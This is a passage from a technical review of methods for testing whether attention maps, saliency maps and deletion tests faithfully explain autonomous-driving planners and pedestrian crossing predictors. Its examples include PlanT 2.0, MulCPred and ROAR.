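Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, measure changes in the planned path directly. They study three planners, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD, which receive images from six cameras around the car. They divide the images into small regions and search for a set $S$ that maximises

$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2+\lambda_2\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2 .$$

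Here $\hat y$ is the original path, $\hat y(S)$ is the path when only the regions in $S$ remain visible, and $\hat y(V\setminus S)$ is the path when those regions are masked. If $S$ is a good set, showing only its regions reproduces the original path, and masking them changes it.

Yang and colleagues compared their search with RISE, which scores regions using randomly masked copies of the input, and with EAGLE, a slower and more thorough search. They deleted regions in the order each map gave and measured how well the planner kept its original path. Lower scores indicate better maps. Across the three planners, RISE scored 0.25 to 0.42, their search 0.11 to 0.21, and EAGLE 0.08 to 0.15. The two searches had an advantage because they choose regions by nearly the same quantity that the test measures, using the same masks. The comparison left out attention and gradient maps, though Yang and colleagues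 warn that attention in such planners may be detached from the visual evidence.

Three measures of a map's concentration, which don't depend on the deletion scores, also predicted whether the planned path would hit an obstacle, with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Statistics on the number and layout of visible objects reached only 0.55 to 0.64. The maps therefore contain information about when these planners fail, even if some maps highlight the wrong regions.

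Few systematic tests of the more common overlays exist in driving. *TuringPAI*, which checked its integrated-gradients maps only by eye, notes that less work has been done on such maps for driving models that combine vision and language. In the closest comparison, on robot arms, *GRAF-VLA* (2026) finds that maps combining attention with gradients identify influential image regions better than attention alone on one benchmark, and about equally well on another. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool for testing driver-assistance systems, uses Grad-CAM maps by default and can blur or cover the most salient pixels, the least salient ones or a random selection of the same size. Running all three tests would provide the control that the PilotNet experiment lacked.

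### When the mask causes the change

An intervention shows that a network responds to a particular alteration of the image, but it doesn't follow that the network is responding to the loss of the object. If $f$ is the steering output, $x$ the original image and $x_{\text{removed}}$ a realistic image of the same street without the object, then

$$f(x)-f(x_{\text{mask}})=\big[f(x)-f(x_{\text{removed}})\big]+\big[f(x_{\text{removed}})-f(x_{\text{mask}})\big].$$

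The first bracket is the effect of the object and the second is the effect of the patch that covers it.

Suppose a planner steers 2.0 degrees to the left when a pedestrian is at the crossing, and would steer 1.5 degrees to the left without the pedestrian. If a black patch over the pedestrian reduces the steering to zero, the masking test shows an effect of 2.0 degrees, although the pedestrian accounts for only 0.5. If the network responds to the dark, upright patch as it would to a pedestrian, the steering stays at 2.0 degrees, and Kim and Canny's filter would delete the pedestrian from the map. Masking can therefore make an object look more or less important than it is.

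The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a basic weakness of deletion tests: masked images can be unlike the network's training data, so the network may not behave normally on them. It also shows that different tests rank the same saliency methods differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that results also depend on the size of the masked areas and on what replaces them. Some researchers fill the masked areas with more realistic values, and others retrain the network on the masked images.

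Blanking the whole image can mislead too. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests general-purpose models that choose actions such as braking from a camera frame. For one model, blank frames seemed to have a clear effect (an association of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1). But 54 of its 144 answers to blank frames contained no readable action, compared with 1 of 144 for real frames, and among the readable answers the association was zero. In another check, one model repeated its answer on only 21 per cent of identical images, so a masking test of such a model also has to measure how much the output varies when the image stays the same.

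Photorealistic removal reduces the second bracket in the equation. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects that driving models had named in their written reasoning. Five people rated the edits from three removal tools. The best tool scored 4.67 out of 5 for also removing shadows, reflections and glare, and the other two scored below 3.5. Manalu and colleagues still discarded scenes with remaining traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. They were testing the models' written reasoning, not saliency maps. After the edits, the reasoning stopped mentioning the erased objects, but the new path did not always match it. The same edits could test a saliency map, by erasing a highlighted car in one copy of the scene and an unhighlighted car in another.

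Even with realistic edits, tests usually measure the effect on one prediction, but a car acts on a long series of them. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that some image and laser-sensor disturbances with little effect on individual predictions led to lane departures or collisions, while others that badly disrupted predictions hardly affected the driving. An image region that changes the steering angle by a tenth of a degree in one frame may therefore matter a great deal if it does so in every frame of a long bend.

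## Removing one object at a time from a driving planner

PlanT, a planner for a simulated car, takes a list of objects as input instead of a camera image. Researchers can therefore delete a car from the list without covering up part of an image, which avoids the main weakness of masking. Three groups have compared the attention weights of PlanT or its successor with another measure of importance.

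### A rule-based driver that sees only one vehicle

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which drives in the CARLA simulator. It represents each vehicle within 30 metres as a box, using six numbers for position, heading, speed, length and width. Two more boxes mark the next stretch of the route. Eight attention layers pass information from these objects to a summary token, and a decoder turns that token into four future positions for the planner's own car. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that has exact information about the other vehicles.

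Renz and colleagues added up the attention weights that the summary token gave each vehicle across all layers and heads. They then let the rule-based driver control the car while it could see only the vehicle with the highest total at each moment, and measured how much of its usual driving score it kept. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material for PlanT*, define that score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, so a full route with one such collision scores 60.

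The rule-based driver kept 96.8 per cent of its usual score when it saw only the vehicle selected using PlanT's attention weights, compared with 29.1 per cent when it saw only the nearest vehicle. The attention weights therefore contain good information about which vehicle a careful driver should brake for. The test is lenient in one respect, because a wrong choice does not lower the score when no braking is needed.

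Renz and colleagues also tried a second planner, PlanCNN, which receives the same information drawn as an image. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they deleted one vehicle at a time and ranked the vehicles by how far the planned positions moved. With vehicles chosen by this ranking, the rule-based driver kept 82.8 per cent of its score. The planners differed as well as the ranking methods, so this result doesn't show that attention is a better guide than deletion. Comparing the methods would have required deleting vehicles from PlanT's input, which Renz and colleagues did not try.

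Their score can even penalise a faithful map. Suppose PlanT plans to drive straight through a junction and ignores a car crossing its path. A faithful map would show that car in a pale colour, so the rule-based driver would not see it and would collide with it, which would lower the score. A map that showed the car in bright red would score well but misrepresent PlanT's plan.

Planners of this kind do make such mistakes. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) placed the newer version of the planner behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic blocking the way around it. When they rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had already begun to pull out, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenes. The training data contained only successful manoeuvres, so the planner had learned that a car at that angle has a clear road. An attention or saliency map that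 highlighted the oncoming cars would look sensible in these scenes, even if deleting those cars left the plan unchanged.

### Labels from human drivers

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They recruited 188 licensed drivers to annotate 409 bird's-eye videos of simulated traffic. Each person marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch if they had to take over the car at the end of a video. At least five people annotated each video, and an object counted as important if three or more of them marked it.

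The main measure was average precision, which is 1 when a ranking puts every important object above every unimportant one. Ranking objects by PlanT's attention scored 0.572, ranking them by distance from the car scored 0.630, and treating them all as equally important scored 0.159. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study as evidence that attention can be accurate, which seems generous given that distance alone did slightly better.

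Ranking vehicles by distance did far worse than ranking them by attention in Renz and colleagues' test, probably because that test used only the top-ranked vehicle. The nearest vehicle is often harmless, for example when it is driving away. Gupta and colleagues' measure covers the whole ranking, and their annotators also marked objects that could become dangerous later, many of which were close by.

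Gupta and colleagues tested LAV, a planner that uses a laser scanner, by removing the scanner's points for one vehicle at a time and recording how far the planned path moved. Measured against human labels, ranking objects this way had an average precision of 0.466, lower than PlanT's attention. Some of the low score reflects LAV's errors, such as planning to slow down after a truck was removed. But the result also supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to test faithfulness with human labels, since a direct measurement of each object's effect on the planner's output scored poorly against them.

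*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that stops before a junction and gives way. People labelled such a car as important in Gupta and colleagues' dataset, but adding it to an empty scene did not change the path planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system. People may also overlook what a planner does use. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the planner PlanT 2.0 steers around roadworks because of the cones. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign standing in the lane, the planned path went straight on.

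### Deleting every object from PlanT 2.0's input

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran the missing experiment on PlanT 2.0. This version also receives pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs, some static obstacles and a simple map of the road, but not its own car's speed. It has the same eight layers of eight attention heads, and it learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, another rule-based driver.

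PlanT 2.0 outputs two sets of points. Eight waypoints show where the car should be at quarter-second intervals, and the third and fourth determine the planned speed. Twenty path points, a metre apart, determine the steering. Each point has its own token, so each has its own attention weights.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez simulated more than 80,000 scenes in two of CARLA's towns. In each scene they deleted every object in turn, ran the planner again and calculated the object's relevance:

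$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}}-v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\;\frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right).$$

Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned speed with all objects present, $v_o$ is the planned speed without object $o$, and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. Suppose deleting a slow car ahead raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres. Then $R_o$ is the larger of 2.0 and 0.2, so the car is relevant.

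The two constants are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 marks each object with its place in the input list, so listing the same objects in a different order changes the output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile. Some allowance is necessary because deleting an object also moves every later object up one place.

### Last layer, sum and rollout

To compare attention with relevance, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez had to turn 64 tables of weights into one score per object, and they tried three methods. Let $A^{(l,h)}_{y,o}$ be the weight from output token $y$ to object $o$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and let $A^{(l)}$ be the average table for layer $l$.

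- **Last** uses only the final layer, $A^{(8)}_{y,o}$.
- **Sum** adds the weights from every head and layer, $\sum_{l,h}A^{(l,h)}_{y,o}$, as Renz and colleagues did.
- **Rollout** multiplies the layers together, to follow information that reaches the output through other objects.

Rollout comes from Abnar and Zuidema, who represent the residual connections by giving each token half of its own previous content:

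$$\hat A=\tilde A^{(8)}\tilde A^{(7)}\cdots\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I .$$

Suppose a network has two layers. In the first layer, a car's token gives 0.4 of its attention to a truck and 0.6 to itself, while the output token attends only to itself. In the second, the output token splits its attention equally between itself and the car. Last and Sum both give the car 0.5 and the truck 0. Rollout includes residual connections, which reduce the output token's second-layer weight on the car to 0.25 and make the car's representation after the first layer 0.8 car and 0.2 truck. Rollout therefore gives the car 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and the truck 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

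Abnar and Zuidema's tests on language models gave some reason to hope that rollout would do well. In a six-layer network that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, they blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with attention at the final layer. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger pretrained model that judges film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

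Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and everything the network does between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's internal representations change.

Finally, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez added up each object's scores over the 20 path points and the two waypoints that set the speed. They ranked the objects by total and divided each total by the next one down. The cut-off falls at the first ratio above a threshold β, and every object ranked above the cut-off counts as relevant according to attention. With totals of 0.30, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.11, the ratios are 1.07, 2.33 and 1.09. A β of 1.05 marks only the first object, 1.1 or 2.0 marks the top two, and 2.5 marks none.

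### How often attention matched the deletions

Recall is the share of relevant objects that the attention score marked, and precision is the share of marked objects that were relevant. The results below are for Sum.

| Measure | Single lane, straight | Several lanes, straight | Single lane, intersection | Several lanes, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
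| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object marked | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects marked | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

"Single lane" means one lane in each direction. The recall figures use a β of 1.1 and the precision figures a β of 2.0, the settings at which Sum had its best recall and its best precision, respectively. No single setting produced both sets of figures.

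On single-lane straights, the relevant object is nearly always the car ahead, and Sum nearly always marked it. But Sum also marked the car ahead when that car made no difference, for example when it was driving fast enough not to slow anyone down. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from PDM-Lite, which sets its speed according to the distance and relative speed of the object in front.

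Last had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Rollout had higher precision than Sum but lower recall. Rollout multiplies attention across layers, so an object scores highly only if it receives attention in many of them. Rollout can therefore miss an object that influences the plan through only a few heads. Sum catches such objects, but it also marks objects that receive a few strong weights without affecting the plan.

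Even when all three methods found every relevant object, they separated relevant from irrelevant objects only weakly. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times as large for measured relevance as for attention. Part of the gap arises because deleting a distant car can have almost no effect, while softmax always gives it a positive weight. Still, an overlay coloured in proportion to these attention scores would leave many irrelevant objects clearly visible.

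### The car ahead and the car crossing

In one intersection scene, the car directly in front is leaving the junction while another car crosses the planner's path. Deleting the crossing car changes the plan, but deleting the leading car does not. Sum marks only the leading car, so both recall and precision are zero.

To see how this can happen, suppose the planned speed is 3.0 metres per second with both cars present, 3.4 without the leading car and 8.0 without the crossing car, and that the path stays the same. The leading car's relevance is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2, and the crossing car's is 5.0/2.0 = 2.5. Let their attention scores be 0.30 and 0.20, with 0.05 for the next object. The first ratio is 1.5, so a β of 1.1 marks the leading car and stops. (These numbers are invented.)

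A high weight on a harmless leading car is not necessarily a fault in the planner, which may need the car's position and speed to determine that the car is not in the way. Kim and Canny similarly expected attention to pass on anything that might matter. Someone looking at the overlay, however, would conclude that the planner was slowing for the wrong car.

Changing the cut-off would also change the result for the invented numbers. With a β of 2.0, the first ratio would be too small, the second would be large enough at 4.0, and the rule would mark both cars. The published example doesn't show whether the crossing car was a close second in the real ranking or far down the list.

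### Which results depend on the cut-off and the noise floors

The cut-off rule makes the recall of about 48 per cent for two relevant objects hard to interpret. At a β of 1.1, the rule marks only the top object whenever its score is more than 1.1 times the next one. When that happens in a scene with two relevant objects, recall can't exceed 50 per cent, even if attention ranked those objects first and second. Recall would likely fall just below 50 per cent if the rule usually marked one object and that object was usually relevant. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez take the figure as evidence that attention seldom identifies several relevant objects. Counting how often attention ranked the two relevant objects first and second would test that properly.

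The noise floors mainly affect precision. The speed floor of 2.0 metres per second is 7.2 kilometres per hour, a fifth of the 36 kilometres per hour that Gerstenecker and colleagues describe as regular driving in one of their scenarios. The path floor is an average distance of 1.5 metres over the 20 points. If two paths start together and separate steadily, they end almost 2.9 metres apart at that average, which is close to a typical lane width. An object that makes the planner slow down slightly or move half a metre to one side therefore counts as irrelevant, and marking it counts as an error.

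With lower floors, more objects would count as relevant, so precision would stay the same or rise, though how much is unknown. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could have reduced the noise by running each scene in many random orders, with and without the object, and comparing the averages. Averaging over 100 independent orders would cut the random variation to about a tenth of that in a single run.

Precision also depends on how often anything in the scene matters. Unlike recall, it includes scenes without a relevant object, where every marked object is an error. The rule compares attention scores only with one another, so it can't detect when all the objects are unimportant. This may explain much of the difference between about 25 per cent on straight roads and 50 per cent at intersections, where Lusvarghi and Gozalvez note that more objects could affect the plan. Comparing the rule with picking a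 random object, or the nearest object ahead, would have shown how much the attention weights add.

The attention score also favors the path over speed. Relevance uses the larger of the speed change and the path change, but the attention score sums attention from two speed tokens and 20 path tokens. An object that affects only the speed, and receives attention mainly from the speed tokens, can therefore get a low score. Separate attention scores for speed and path would be a fairer test.

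Like masking, deleting one object at a time can miss redundant objects. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo described such a case earlier in 2026, in which two approaching cars each prevent a left turn at a T-junction. For that reason, they added objects to an empty scene in that study. In the later experiment, deleting either car would have left the plan unchanged, so an attention map that highlighted both would have been counted wrong for each.

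The recall figures for scenes with one relevant object are the most reliable. These objects had large effects by definition, and recall was measured at the most lenient threshold. Even so, Sum failed to mark the relevant object in about 15 per cent of the intersection scenes that had only one. Noise may have made a few objects look relevant, but probably not many, since no single-lane straight scene contained two relevant objects. The uneven weighting of speed and path may explain some of the failures.

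The poor result for Last is also fairly reliable, because all three methods were tested on the same scenes, with the same floors and cut-off rule. It matters because many papers draw attention maps from the last layer alone.

### Attention combined with gradients

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested only scores that a car could calculate while driving, so they left out gradient-based methods, which take longer. But speed hardly matters to someone investigating a manoeuvre afterwards. Their title, *Attention Is Not Relevance*, is broader than their evidence, which covers three ways of combining raw attention weights.

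The best-known alternative comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). It multiplies each layer's attention relevance $R^{(l)}$, calculated by propagating the output backwards, by the gradient $\nabla A^{(l)}$ of the output with respect to the attention weights. It then keeps the positive values, averages over heads and multiplies the layers together as rollout does:

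$$C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(L)},\qquad \bar A^{(l)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\right)^+\right].$$

The paper criticizes rollout for giving the same map whichever output one wants to explain. This problem is less serious for PlanT 2.0 because each planned point has its own token. But rollout, unlike a gradient, still can't distinguish an object that moves a point forwards from one that moves it sideways.

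*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that gradients also account for the nonlinear steps that rollout omits. Keeping only positive values makes sense for evidence in favour of a class, but when applied to a planner, it could discard a car that makes the planner slow down, because that car has a negative effect on speed. Using absolute values, or explaining the reduction in speed instead, would avoid this.

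Some evidence from driving suggests that such additions help. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) took a network that predicts driving actions from images and weighted its attention by the length of the value vectors and by gradients averaged over slightly altered inputs. The resulting maps ranked pixels by importance better than other attention-based methods did. Nobody has yet shown whether a similar score would have found the crossing car in PlanT 2.0's intersection scene.

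### What one simulated planner can tell about predictors

PlanT 2.0 may not be typical even of planners. On Bench2Drive, a set of short routes, its driving score was 92.4, close to PDM-Lite's 97.0. On CARLA's much longer validation routes, it scored 28.6 on a related scale, less than half of PDM-Lite's 61.6. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute many of its errors to repetitive scenarios and a rigid expert, and warn that some of these errors may be specific to CARLA. A planner trained on varied human driving might distribute its attention differently.

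The evidence is even more indirect for trajectory predictors. A predictor can often extrapolate from the target agent's own braking, as with the van at the red light, whereas PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed and depends more on the objects around it. Deleting a neighbour may therefore change a predictor's output less often than deleting an object changes PlanT 2.0's. If the attention weights still have to add up to 1, more of the highlighted neighbours could have little effect on the prediction.

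## Progressive removal and shuffling of inputs in pedestrian crossing prediction

A crossing predictor estimates the probability that a pedestrian will walk into the road in front of the car. It is closely related to a trajectory predictor, but it outputs one probability instead of a set of paths, so changes in its output are easy to track as inputs are removed. Researchers have tested these networks by deleting inputs in order of claimed importance and by shuffling one input across samples.

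PCPA, a widely used crossing predictor, takes four types of input: the image around the pedestrian, the pedestrian's body pose, the bounding box (the rectangle that marks the pedestrian in each video frame) and the motion of the car carrying the camera. It encodes each type separately and combines them with attention, which gives each type a weight.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes parts of the complete input one at a time, most important first, and records the output after each step. Plotting these outputs gives a MoRF (most relevant first) curve. If the ranking is right, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

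Feng, Carballo and colleagues (2024), in *MulCPred*, calculate the area under a deletion curve as

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{f_k+f_{k-1}}{2},$$

where $f_k$ is the output after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of inputs. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian a 0.90 probability of crossing, and 0.20 once all four inputs are gone. Two overlays rank the inputs in opposite orders.

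| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, speed, image, pose | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pose, image, speed, box | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

For the first order, the four averages of neighbouring outputs are 0.65, 0.35, 0.275 and 0.225, which add up to 1.50. Dividing by 5 gives 0.30, so the first overlay is the more faithful one for this pedestrian. The area depends only on the order, so weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 can score the same as four nearly equal weights, even though the two overlays would look very different.

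Deletion and insertion can favour different overlays. In another scene, deleting the speed lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, while deleting the box lowers it to 0.85, because the image also shows where the pedestrian is. But the box alone produces 0.55, compared with 0.40 for the speed alone. Deletion therefore favours an overlay that ranks the speed first, while insertion favours one that ranks the box first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of test. For example, an engineer who wants to know what happens if the speed sensor fails needs the deletion result.

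### MulCPred's concept weights and PCPA's attention

MulCPred predicts whether a pedestrian will cross using 50 learned patterns, called concepts, ten for each of five input types. It multiplies the strength of each concept in the scene by a learned weight and adds up the results. A weight can be negative if the concept counts against crossing. Feng and colleagues present these weights as the explanation for the prediction.

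Ordinary deletion curves do not allow for negative scores, so Feng and colleagues changed the procedure. They begin with all negatively weighted concepts removed, which should give the highest possible output. They then remove the positive concepts, largest first, and finally restore the negative ones, starting with those closest to zero. For example, if four concepts have weights of +2, +1, −1 and −3, they start with only the +2 and +1 concepts present, remove +2 and then +1, and then restore −1 and then −3. If the weights are right, the output falls at every step.

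The test covered PCPA's attention weights and MulCPred's concept weights on two sets of driving videos, TITAN from Tokyo and PIE from Toronto. The second task in the table is recognising actions such as walking, running and sitting.

| Task | PCPA, attention weights | MulCPred, concept weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, TITAN | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Actions, TITAN | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Crossing, PIE | 0.65 | 0.52 |

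MulCPred's areas are smaller than PCPA's on all three tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that MulCPred's explanations are more faithful. They say PCPA's areas are larger because its attention weights do not represent how an input type relates to a particular action.

Much of MulCPred's advantage follows from its design. The strength of a concept is never negative, so removing a positively weighted concept can only lower an action's score or leave it unchanged (before the network converts scores into probabilities). The direction of each step was therefore almost guaranteed, but the test could still have exposed a poor removal order, because a concept with a large weight may be barely present in a scene, just as a large attention weight may fall on a small value vector. The test also removes concepts rather than pixels, so it doesn't evaluate the heatmaps that Feng and colleagues draw to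 show where in the image a concept occurs.

PCPA's attention is also at a disadvantage because it gives one ranking for both possible answers. In the worked example, the probabilities of not crossing under the first order are 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, which give an area of 0.50. The average over the two answers is 0.40. The second order gives areas of 0.56 and 0.24, which also average 0.40. Any single ranking of four inputs gets exactly this average, because the two probabilities always add up to 1. Feng and colleagues write that they averaged over all samples and classes, but PCPA's crossing areas of 0.62 and 0.65 are well above 0.40, so they probably scored each sample only for its own class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* handles this mismatch better by also averaging the maps of class-specific methods over all classes, so that neither these maps nor the attention maps have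 information about the class.

The models also differ in their number of inputs. Removing one of PCPA's four inputs takes away a whole stream of video or motion data, a much larger change than removing one of MulCPred's 50 concepts. The formula's divisor, $L+1$, helps PCPA because it lowers the area more when there are fewer inputs. A curve that never falls below 1 gets an area of 0.80 with four inputs and 0.98 with 50. Dividing by $L$ instead would raise PCPA's areas to about 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81, and MulCPred's only to 0.46, 0.38 and 0.53.

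Even so, the gap doesn't show that PCPA's attention ranks its inputs badly. PCPA's area might be large for every order, perhaps because its output stays high even after all its inputs are removed. Four inputs have only 24 orders, so Feng and colleagues could have tested them all and reported how the attention order ranked among them. They compared their own method with a competitor and gave no result for a random order in either network.

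Another of their experiments suggests that judging concepts by eye can mislead. In the network trained on PIE, they kept only the 13 of 50 concepts that they could recognise and considered relevant, then tested the reduced network on TITAN. Accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.57, which they interpret as better generalisation. But the AUC for telling crossing from non-crossing pedestrians fell from 0.56 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

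The same group's next network, presented in *Sparse Prototype Network for Explainable Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (Feng, Carballo and Takeda, 2024), also predicts pedestrians' paths, so a deletion test on it would have been directly relevant to trajectory predictors. Instead, the paper scores explanations by taking the difference between a pattern's strongest responses and its average response, and dividing it by the variance. Training with two extra penalties raised this score from 69 to 306. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because one penalty shrinks the responses and halving every response doubles the score. The score also measures only how selective a pattern is, not whether the prediction depends on it.

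### Areas that depend on confidence

Halving all of a network's outputs, so that it starts at 0.45 instead of 0.90, reduces the area from 0.30 to 0.15 even though the ranking is the same. Less confident predictions can therefore seem to have more faithful explanations.

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured how strong this effect is on real street scenes. The network detects pedestrians and doesn't predict what they will do, but the images come from PIE and JAAD, two datasets commonly used for crossing prediction. Florez-Zela took 300 detected pedestrians from each dataset, deleted up to half of the image around each one in order of saliency, and recorded how the detection weakened.

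The area had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial strength of the detection on JAAD and 0.70 on PIE. On PIE, it averaged 0.083 for the third of pedestrians detected with the least confidence and 0.200 for the third detected with the most. Most of this difference disappears after dividing by each group's average initial strength, which gives about 0.25 and 0.27. Without that adjustment, the maps would seem least faithful where the detector is most confident. Florez-Zela therefore compares only detections of similar initial strength. The maps still scored worse on PIE than on JAAD in the middle of the range, so a result from one city's streets may not hold for another's.

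Feng and colleagues compared two different networks without controlling for confidence. If PCPA was more confident than MulCPred, its areas would have been larger even if the rankings were equally good. Comparing two maps of the same prediction avoids this problem because both curves start at the same output. Florez-Zela also made this kind of comparison. D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, had an average area of 0.112, while EigenCAM, which summarises one layer's activations regardless of which detection they support, had 0.350. The gap is large, but D-RISE has the advantage of using the same kind of masking as the test.

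### From a probability to a path

Deletion curves must be adapted for predicted speeds or positions. A class probability usually starts high and falls towards a low value as inputs are removed, but a predicted speed has no such natural end points and may rise, fall and rise again. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) therefore measures the area between the curve and a straight line from the first output to the last.

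Suppose the van's predicted speed after three seconds is 4.0 metres per second with all four neighbours present and 8.0 without them. Deleting the pedestrian adds 3.0, deleting the two cars adds 0.5 and 0.3, and deleting the cyclist adds 0.2. Deleting them in that order gives speeds of 4.0, 7.0, 7.5, 7.8 and 8.0, while the straight line runs through 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The curve is above the line by 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8 at the three middle points, so the area is 4.3. The reverse order gives −4.3.

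Hama and colleagues prove that a random order has an expected area of zero if each input's effect is independent of the others, as in this example. Zero then has a clear meaning, unlike the areas of 0.62 and 0.45 in MulCPred's test. Interactions between inputs shift the expected area away from zero. To correct for this, they also run the inputs in the opposite direction, to lower the output as fast as possible, and measure the area between the two curves. For a random order, the expected area between the curves is zero even when inputs interact.

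They also show that ranking inputs by Shapley value doesn't always give the best possible curve when inputs interact. In their experiments, which used data on house prices and particle physics rather than traffic, a Shapley-based method was the best overall, and integrated gradients was nearly as good and much faster.

The straight-line method handles one number at a time, but a path contains many. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) uses a test that would suit whole paths. The test masks part of the input to a network that estimates a person's pulse from video, then measures how far the output moves from the original. It leaves out the true pulse so that the network's accuracy cannot affect the result. For a trajectory predictor, the equivalent distance would be the ADE between the predicted paths before and after a deletion.

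The test compares inputs in pairs instead of deleting them cumulatively. If the input with the higher score also has the larger effect, the difference between the two scores is added to a total; otherwise it is subtracted. The result is this total divided by the sum of all the differences, and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an overlay gives the nearer car 0.5, the pedestrian 0.3 and the cyclist 0.2, and that deleting them one at a time moves the van's path by 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 metres. The car and the pedestrian are in the wrong order, which subtracts 0.2, and the other two pairs add 0.3 and 0.1. The result is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. This method penalises an overlay more for a bright colour on an irrelevant car than for two similar colours in the wrong order.

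Pairwise comparison also avoids a problem with cumulative deletion. If removing the pedestrian moves the path half a metre to the left and then removing the cyclist moves it half a metre to the right, the distance from the original path returns to zero even though both removals changed the path.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deletion can change the output simply because the network has never seen anything like the damaged input, as in the masking tests of planners. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, a trained classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New classifiers trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information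 had survived, so most of the original drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), calculates a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of such maps did much better.

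Hooker and colleagues illustrated the case for retraining with artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs were informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until the useless inputs were gone.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections at several levels of removal, with five training runs each time, so they had to train well over a thousand networks. Retraining a crossing predictor without one of its four input types takes much less computation, and researchers often do this when they design one. But testing a ranking that differs from one pedestrian to the next requires altering every sample separately, as in ROAR.

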